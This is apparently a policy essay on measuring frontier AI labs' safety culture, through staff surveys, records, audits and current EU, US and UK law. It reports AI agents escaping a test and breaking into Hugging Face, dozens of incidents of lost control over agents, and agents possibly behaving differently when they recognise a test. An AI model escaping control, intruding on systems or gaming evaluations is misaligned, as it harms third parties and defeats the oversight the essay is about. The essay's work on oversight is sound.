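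The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had written it into its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, if AI plausibly accounts for the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

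Anthropic's sentence may have been an honest best guess, since the company thought its estimate was probably too high. Anthropic also gave METR the text that exposed the discrepancy. But the public version left out most of the company's doubt, which made Anthropic look more clearly on the safe side of its own threshold. The omission falls well short of fraud, but a reader of the public report could not have detected it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

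METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

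Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The evaluators report that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement.

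The terms for publishing outside reviews have varied. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. In November METR could disclose where Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether this mattered to the findings. But these terms depend on the lab's goodwill. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks commits a company to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

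In the same August report, Anthropic made the more embarrassing admission that it had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This is evidence of poor control, but also of some willingness to report bad news. A lab that hid a similar lapse would look better to anyone who relied on published reports.

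METR set out to check how fast research was moving, not to examine safety culture. Still, its review is better evidence than a rating of documents, because it compared what Anthropic told the public with what the company had written privately. Other labs may be more or less candid than Anthropic, and a lab that never lets an evaluator in will avoid this kind of finding.

### The missing staff survey

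The Future of Life Institute's standard is that a company should publish at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of its staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute's entries for the nine companies list no such survey. British banks would probably have fallen short of 70% in 2019, when 28% of their staff said they would worry about the consequences of raising a concern and some of the other 72% gave neutral answers.

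Anthropic has also asked its staff what its models can do. Its February 2026 report based a conclusion about the risk of AI automating research mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In October, staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls and said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because it estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures can differ because an employee who writes code much faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

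These polls asked about productivity, which a company can partly check against its output. It can't check answers about fear of speaking up in the same way, but staff know more about their own fears than about the pace of a whole company's research. The labs may already ask about this privately, as many large employers do. If so, a regulator could learn more from those results than from grading published policies again.

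## How could the safety culture of an AI lab be measured?

A regulator could measure an AI lab's safety culture, within limits, by anonymously surveying staff about what they expect to happen if they object, and by checking the lab's records of what happened when safety conflicted with a launch. Under principles published by the NRC, nuclear operators should recognise the pitfalls of relying on a narrow set of indicators and combine self-assessment with independent oversight.

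### Questions for staff

Most of the 36 statements that the FSCB put to bank staff would work unchanged at an AI lab. Engineers can judge just as well as bankers whether leaders mean what they say, whether colleagues ignore misconduct, and whether the organisation "focuses primarily on short-term results".

Six of the statements are about customers and need replacing, because the people a dangerous model harms may never have bought anything from the lab. A lab may even launch a model early for its customers' sake. A statement about respect for Risk and Compliance should name the lab's safety and security teams instead. The hardest statement to adapt says that people in the respondent's area can identify risks. Confidence about this is probably a good sign in a bank, but nobody yet knows all the ways an AI model might cause harm, so a lab where everyone is confident may be complacent.

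The Financial Services Culture Board found it better to ask people about their colleagues than about themselves, because people tend to overestimate their own qualities. In 2016 its survey asked staff how clearly they understood the behaviour expected of them, and from 2017 it asked how clearly people in their area did. Nuclear workers were also rating themselves when nearly all of them agreed that raising concerns was their responsibility.

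These four questions would cover the subjects that matter most at a lab:

| Subject | Question | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Launch pressure | In the past 12 months, has your team shortened or skipped a planned safety test to meet a date? | New |
| Test results | When a safety test gives an unclear result, the release waits until someone has explained it. (Agree or disagree) | Nuclear decision-making |
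| Raising concerns | In the past 12 months, have you had a concern about safety? If so, did you raise it, and did anyone act on it? | FSCB questions from 2018 |
| Consequences | If I raised a concern that delayed a launch, I would worry about the consequences for me. (Agree or disagree) | FSCB statement on fear |

The question about test results comes from an NRC description of conservative decision-making, in which staff reject an option unless someone can show that it is safe. AI test results are often unclear. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions.

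Two of the questions are about events because an investigator can compare the answers with the lab's test schedules. If a third of a team remember skipping tests and the schedules show every test took place, either the staff or the schedules are wrong. Opinions are harder to check. In November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race to win ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relayed a report by Axios. A survey could show what share of their colleagues agreed.

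A badly worded survey question can make the answers useless. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who had kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of the few companies that build the most capable models.

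The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists three survey results as signs of a healthy risk culture: staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework. A lab could achieve the last two with an hour of training. Comfort in raising concerns is much harder to teach, so it is the most useful of the three to track.

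### How many replies are enough?

A survey estimates the views of a whole group from the people who reply. If the replies are a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

where N is the number of people in the group, n is the number who reply and p is the share who give a particular answer. Setting p to 0.5 gives the widest margin, which is the cautious choice and the one the FSCB made. The second fraction corrects for small groups. It shrinks as more of the group replies and reaches zero when everyone does, since there is then nobody left to guess about.

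Suppose an AI lab has 5,000 staff, including a safety team of 60, and gets the 34% response rate that the FSCB got in its weakest years.

| Group | Staff | Replies | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lab | 5,000 | 1,700 | 1.9 points |
| Safety team | 60 | 20 | 18.0 points |
| Safety team, better response | 60 | 41 | 8.7 points |

The result is precise for the whole lab but much less so for the safety team. If 20 people in the team reply and half of them say they fear the consequences of speaking up, the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 68%. The FSCB accepted a margin of 9 points for firms with fewer than 300 staff. To meet that standard, the safety team would need 41 replies, a response rate of 68%. The margin for 41 replies would appear to be 15 points without the correction for small groups.

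Changes from year to year are even harder to detect, because both years' results are uncertain. With 41 replies each year, the team's result would have to change by about 12 points to rule out chance. For comparison, bank staff's belief in their leaders' sincerity rose by 11 points over the whole FSCB survey period.

As in the FSCB's survey, people who reply may also differ from those who don't. If 34% of staff reply and 80% of them feel safe raising concerns, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 27%, if nobody else feels safe, to 93%, if everybody else does. Neither extreme is likely, but at a 68% response rate the range narrows to between 54% and 86%. A lab would therefore do better to work on raising the response rate than to add questions. It could keep the survey short and let staff complete it in working time. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a pilot at an industrial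 company, kept its questionnaire short to get more replies, though it still had 62 items and 12 questions about the respondent.

Fast growth can also raise a lab's score even if nobody's views change, because new employees tend to be more positive, as the FSCB found. Suppose 80% of first-year staff and 60% of the rest feel safe raising concerns. If hiring increases first-year staff from a fifth of the workforce to half, the lab's score rises from 64% to 70%. Results should therefore be reported separately by length of service.

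### Keeping answers anonymous

If a lab breaks down a 60-person team's survey results by gender, four bands of length of service and three office locations, the 24 groups will average 2.5 people, and a manager could work out who said what. The FSCB published no results for any demographic group with fewer than ten responses, and an AI lab should adopt at least that rule.

The rule needs two additions. A manager who has the results for all 41 people who replied, and for the 33 researchers among them, can work out the result for the other eight by subtraction. The survey's operator must therefore withhold the researchers' result as well, or combine the eight with another group. The rule must also cover unanimous answers, because if all 12 members of a group say they fear their manager, the manager knows what each of them answered.

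Written survey comments are riskier for staff at an AI lab than at a bank, because the lab has language models that might identify the author by writing style. The FSCB's standard survey asked staff for only three words to describe their organisation, and three words reveal little about who wrote them.

Employees who own shares have further reasons not to answer a safety survey honestly. In the survey Mousicos reports, 40% of those asked why they had stayed silent said they feared losing equity or vesting (the process by which employees earn their shares over time). Employees without that fear still have a reason to flatter the company. If someone holds $2 million of shares and thinks that a bad result would leak and reduce their value by 1%, they would expect an honest answer to cost them $20,000.

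A technique called randomised response would help. Each person tosses a coin in private before answering whether they have kept quiet about a safety concern in the past year. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the operator can still work out the total:

share who kept quiet = 2 × (share who said yes) − 1

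If 62.5% say yes, about 25% kept quiet. This method makes the estimate less precise. The margin would be about 4 points with 1,700 replies, but nearly 30 with 41. The method therefore works for the whole lab but not for the safety team, where anonymity is weakest. For a team that small, confidential interviews by an outsider are probably better than a questionnaire.

### Records that are harder to fake

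In the mid-1990s inspectors discovered many unresolved safety problems at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. The licence for its first reactor required the operators to let used fuel cool for 150 hours after a shutdown before moving it out of the core, but they frequently started earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). Comparing the time of the shutdown with the time of the first fuel transfer was enough to detect this habit, without a questionnaire.

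AI labs produce similar records, because most of their work happens on computers that log times and names. Five would be particularly useful:

| Record | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from concern to decision | Days until someone with authority decides, and the age of the oldest open concern | The lab closes easy concerns quickly and leaves awkward ones open |
| Launches delayed for safety | Delays as a share of requests for more time | Staff stop asking |
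| Overruled safety advice | Launches that went ahead against written advice, with the name of the person who decided | Advisers put their objections in conversation, not in writing |
| Near-miss reports | Reports by type and severity | A fall may mean more silence |
| Exit interviews | Answers to the same questions from everyone who leaves | People stay polite while they still hold shares |

Managers can manipulate all of these measures, but that takes more effort than manipulating survey scores and leaves evidence. To hide a decision to overrule the safety team, for example, a manager has to persuade several people not to mention it in their emails.

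The share of safety requests that a lab grants matters more than the number it grants. KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed a model's release over safety concerns. This was a good sign, but it would be a weaker one if the safety team had asked for ten delays that year than if it had asked for one. If a lab grants every request for more time, but many of its staff say in the survey that they had a concern and didn't raise it, the perfect record comes from a lack of requests.

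The same story covered David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI and published an essay calling its culture broken. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied the company's major launches, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems it finds guarantees periodic failures, which grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson was among the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years there, so an exit interview with him would have covered a large part of its history. A regulator also needs to hear from people who leave without publishing their views, so someone from outside the lab should interview everyone who leaves, preferably some months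 after they go.

Labs would have to agree on definitions, or one lab would count as a "concern" what another treated as a passing remark. The American nuclear industry had this problem and asked its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for help. From December 2011 the commission held public workshops that produced a shared vocabulary for safety culture, so that plants' own assessments and government inspections would use the same terms.

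Each record also needs a threshold, set in advance, that forces someone to act. Campos and colleagues propose this for dangerous capabilities, so that a model that reaches a certain test score must have a required level of protection. A lab's board could set similar thresholds for its safety culture. For example, if any safety concern stays open for more than 30 days, the board would have to discuss it at its next meeting.

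### Why a rise in reports can be good news

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. At a lab, one might be an engineer noticing that a safety filter was off before anybody had exploited the gap. The number of reports depends on how many near misses there are and on how many of them staff report:

reports = near misses × share reported

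Suppose a lab has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 10. The next year it has only 60, but staff trust the reporting system more and report half, or 30. Reports have tripled even though the lab has become safer. A regulator who punished the increase would discourage staff from reporting.

To separate the two causes, the regulator needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, as Edmondson had in patients' charts. An AI lab could search its computer logs. Suppose staff report 30 near misses, a search finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Staff then reported half of the near misses found in the search. If they also reported half of those the search missed, there were about 60 in all. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

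The estimate will probably be too low, because staff and software both tend to notice the obvious cases, which makes their lists overlap more than they should. Even so, a reporting rate that climbs from 20% to 50% over three years is better evidence of a healthier culture than any total.

### Work done by AI agents

AI agents do a growing share of a lab's work, writing code and running experiments with little supervision, but a staff survey doesn't cover them. If 60 engineers each supervise 20 agents, the survey covers only 60 of the 1,260 engineers and agents that could skip a test.

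The labs' controls on these agents may also be weaker than those on their products. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

The agents' answers to the survey questions would be weak evidence, because the lab could train them to give good answers. Their conduct is more informative. An auditor could hide 100 flaws in the agents' work, such as a safety test that passes everything it checks, then count how many the agents flag and how many of those their supervisors act on. If the agents flag 80 and the supervisors act on only 40 of them, the supervisors are ignoring half of the warnings they receive. The test would therefore measure the human culture as well as the agents' behaviour. The flaws would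 have to look ordinary, because agents might behave differently if they recognised them as a test.

AI agents are in one way easier to study than people, whose basic assumptions are unwritten. Agents work partly from written instructions, so an auditor can check whether a lab tells them to stop when a safety test fails or to find a way round it. The instructions show what the lab's managers want when they expect no outsider to be reading, but not the habits that the agents picked up in training.

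### Who should run it?

**The lab** could measure its own safety culture most cheaply, and without its secrets leaving the company. EFCOG, the association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommends that a monitoring panel from several departments, such as engineering and quality, collect and interpret the evidence and pass it to the site's leaders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests an internal audit team that answers to the board instead of to executives, with outside specialists where necessary. The team could interview staff and read incident records. But auditors may struggle to stay independent at a fast-moving company whose founders still run it, and employees who are afraid of the lab won't answer its surveys candidly.

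**An industry body** could compare labs with each other, as the FSCB did for banks, but this works badly when there are only a few firms. The FSCB needed at least five firms for a comparison, and several large banks left it. Under the same minimum, if six labs joined and two left, none of the remaining labs would have a benchmark.

**An outside auditor** would be more independent, and could see more than a survey shows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit:

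- The lowest lasts a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company says. The paper loosely estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- The next takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff in several departments and read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, to compare what the policy says with what people do.
- The highest two involve continuous access and would cost several million dollars a year. They aim to catch deliberate deception, but nobody can carry them out yet.

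A second-level audit suits a study of culture because it can detect carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, though it would probably miss a long-running cover-up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reassess culture once or twice a year, since it changes more slowly than the models, and to do extra reviews after a release or a serious incident. Their biggest worry about auditors' independence is money, because an auditor whom the lab pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient.

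**A regulator** can demand access and records, which nobody else on this list can. When the NRC assesses the culture of a troubled plant, at least two people separately collect information from each group of staff, which guards against one assessor's prejudices. But regulators are short of people who understand AI. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code endorsed a proposal to expand the European AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, according to *AI Act Documents*. Regulators can also have poor cultures themselves, as the Union of Concerned Scientists argued about the NRC. And some staff who would talk to an auditor would not talk to an official who could fine their employer.

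The work is best split between the regulator and an accredited auditor. The regulator would write the same core questions and definitions for every lab and collect the records itself. The auditor would run the survey, keep the individual answers and give the regulator results only for groups large enough to protect respondents' anonymity. A levy on all the labs would pay for the audits, and the regulator would assign the auditors so that a lab could not choose a lenient one. Each lab's board would see its results at the same time as the regulator. At $1 million a lab, auditing six labs would cost about $6 million a year.

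Splitting the work can also create a conflict for the auditor. If an interviewee revealed that an executive had hidden a test result, the auditor would have to choose between keeping the interviewee's confidence and informing the regulator. The auditor could tell the regulator which records to request without naming the source. This usually protects the source, but in a team of 60 only two or three people may have known about the result, which could make the source easy to identify.

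A lab might also refuse to take part. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company denies them access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. That works when the auditor already has a contract and can publish a critical opinion. If a lab never signs a contract, the auditor has nothing to write an opinion about, so the plan depends on whether a government can make labs take part.

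## What does the law already require of AI labs and their executives?

New laws already let governments make AI labs publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union has persuaded several labs to promise a healthy risk culture. The penalties in these laws fall on companies. Individual executives face more legal risk from older laws against misleading customers and investors.

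| Law | What it asks of a lab | Who pays | Largest penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment and incident reports; for signatories, defined responsibilities and a healthy risk culture | Company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since August |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Company | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
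| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, published framework, incident reports | Company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal consumer law | No unfair or deceptive practices | Company, sometimes an executive | Usually a binding order, with fines for breaking it | Investigation under way |
| UK SMCR | Nothing, because it covers financial firms | Senior managers at those firms | Unlimited fine and a ban | In force, but the government is easing it |

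### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Safety culture is not mentioned in these duties but is covered in the safety and security chapter of the code of practice. According to the European Commission, that chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

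The code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a commitment on responsibility. Signatories agree to divide it four ways:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or a similar independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
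- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements work.

A large company that does all this is presumed to have defined its responsibilities properly. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power.

The arrangement resembles the SMCR, which applies to British banks, but is looser. A signatory describes in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility, and the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, does not vet the people who hold the roles.

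Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly communicating the framework to staff.
2. The company allows "clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk".
3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking".
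4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
5. Staff make real use of the internal channels for raising concerns, and the company responds properly to what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate "in any form" against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds.

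This is much more specific than Norway's duty to have a sound culture, which left oil companies to work out what it meant. An inspector could check the last two indicators from documents and employment records. The first three call for judgement, and a company could satisfy the first with a well-written email. Because the seven are only examples, a signatory that never surveys its staff has not necessarily broken its promise. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. It can help a company that wants to do the work, but a company could also copy the section without doing any of it.

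Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. The AI Office judges signatories' compliance against the code. The Commission can fine a lab only for breaking the Act, not for a poor safety culture alone. But a lab that signed the code and then sacked an employee for warning the authorities would struggle to argue that it was managing its risks properly. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

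Two other parts of the code would give a regulator evidence about culture. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, and an investigator would want that record after a disputed launch. They must also give the AI Office unredacted reports on each model, unless national security law requires redactions. The AI Office may therefore see more than the public did when Anthropic left most of its doubts out of its risk report.

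The code gives labs two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That is a weaker reassurance than the immunity Denmark gives air traffic controllers, but it shows that the drafters understood that fear of blame can discourage reporting. They also thought EU protection for whistleblowers was inadequate and asked for a dedicated reporting channel, which the AI Office opened in November 2025.

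The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The company pays the fine, even if one executive made the decision.

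### California

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use their models internally. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

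The law improves accountability mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. The first public allegation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the law may discourage labs from promising much. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

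SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal channel through which staff can report dangers anonymously. Developers must share these reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, without sharing a report with any officer or director it accuses. This makes it harder for a board to claim later that it wasn't told. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to post notices of workers' rights, but thought the protections fell short overall.

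California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a problem may have to rely on general employment law. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a whistleblower who sues can win only an injunction and legal fees. An employee who loses unvested shares worth $2 million could ask a court to stop the retaliation, but SB 53 itself provides no compensation for the loss.

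California relied on older laws when it took a lab to court. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the platform over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, but none under SB 53. The older laws offer a broader set of remedies than SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

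California blames the alleged violations on OpenAI's culture, saying the company put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The American nuclear regulator also uses culture this way, to explain failures that break some other rule. Part of the state's evidence is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified, and that the company had been transparent about the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

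The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the total would be $5 billion. The total will depend far more on how the court counts than on the figure in the statute. Bonta did not sue any executives.

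### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models and companies of about the same size as those covered by SB 53. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own law, which takes effect in 2027.

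New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the definition includes losing control of a model where this causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar incident might not qualify, although a regulator could learn a great deal from it about how a lab runs its tests. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law. Denmark's experience suggests that this confidentiality will encourage candour, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the state responds.

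The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's, so staff depend on New York's general law against retaliation.

The new office that will run the scheme made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Two months later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank regulator, which already makes each bank's highest-ranking executive and its security chief sign a yearly statement about compliance with its cybersecurity rules.

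### The federal government

No federal law requires an AI lab to have a safety framework or a good safety culture. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it states that it does not require licenses. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. The order and the export controls both concern what a model can do, and neither requires a lab to name a responsible executive.

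The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is the agency most likely to question executives. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). The 50 pages of demands sent to each company cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent demands to individuals at other AI companies (Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026)). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

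The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against an executive who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. In 2023 it finalised an order against James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, after a data breach. He has to set up an information security programme at any sizeable business he goes on to lead that collects consumers' data, so the order follows him between jobs, as regulatory references do for British bankers. The FTC usually can't fine anyone for a first deceptive practice, only for breaking an existing order. A deception case against a lab would also depend on showing that the lab's conduct differed from what it told the public, so a lab that had promised little would be harder to pursue.

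### The United Kingdom

The SMCR covers managers at banks that use AI, but not managers at the labs that make it. Suppose a bank uses a lab's model to advise customers who are behind on their loans, and the model gives thousands of them bad advice. The FCA could ask which senior manager was responsible for the service and whether that person took reasonable steps to test and monitor it. It could not ask the same of the lab's chief executive, because the lab is only a supplier. After TSB's IT migration failed, the PRA fined the bank and its chief information officer, but not the supplier that built the platform.

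The arrangement gives banks a reason to ask labs hard questions, but a bank's head of operations can't inspect a lab's safety tests or interview its staff, so it is unclear how much checking would count as reasonable. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee also wanted ministers to start using their powers to bring critical suppliers of AI and cloud computing under the financial regulators' supervision. Regulators would then supervise some suppliers directly, but as companies rather than through their individual executives.

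The FCA opened its own review that month, led by Sheldon Mills, a senior official. The Mills Review looks at how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and was due to report to the FCA's board in the summer. Because it focuses on financial services, it was unlikely to lead to rules for AI labs.

Ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but they had not introduced a bill by the time the committee reported. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a bill in 2025 that would have required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an AI officer, but it did not become law.

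Britain comes closest to making lab executives personally liable in the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers some chatbots that search the web. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can make a company name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer properly, the manager can be guilty too, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Under this rule, an executive could be punished for withholding information about a dangerous product, but not for launching it.

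### Which laws can reach an executive?

Florida is using consumer protection law to try to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused, including its alleged role in mass shootings and suicides. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against Altman and five OpenAI entities, alleges that he chose which features went into production and pushed out the model GPT-4o without enough safety review. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged two alleged gunmen to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police.

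Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under its law, a violation is wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This test is close to the SMCR's reasonable steps standard. But Florida has no statement of responsibilities to rely on, so it must use emails and testimony to establish what Altman decided. It brought its fraud claim only against the companies.

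Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman has moved slowly, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That month the state also asked for limits on OpenAI's development of new models, and it has widened an earlier investigation to consider criminal charges (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Seven private lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 also name Altman (MLex 2025, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*). These cases mostly concern harm to individual users, and courts may find it harder to trace a larger disaster to one person's decision.

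**Company law** offers a second route. OpenAI's main companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware lets shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf for failing, in bad faith, to oversee a central risk. In 2019 its supreme court allowed such a case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused fatal listeria infections, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A lower court held in 2023 that executives owe a similar duty. But a lab's board would probably satisfy this duty if it had a safety committee that met and read its reports, even if the committee made bad decisions. Any damages go to the company, and insurers often pay them.

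**Securities law** is stricter, and it will soon matter more because Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. If the registration document for a share sale is materially misleading, directors and the executives who signed it are liable to investors unless they can prove that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe it was accurate. Parliament dropped a similar burden of proof for British bankers in 2016, before it took effect. Once a company is listed, its chief executive and finance chief must also certify its accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But these laws protect people who buy shares, so an executive who accurately describes a reckless safety policy to investors has not broken them.

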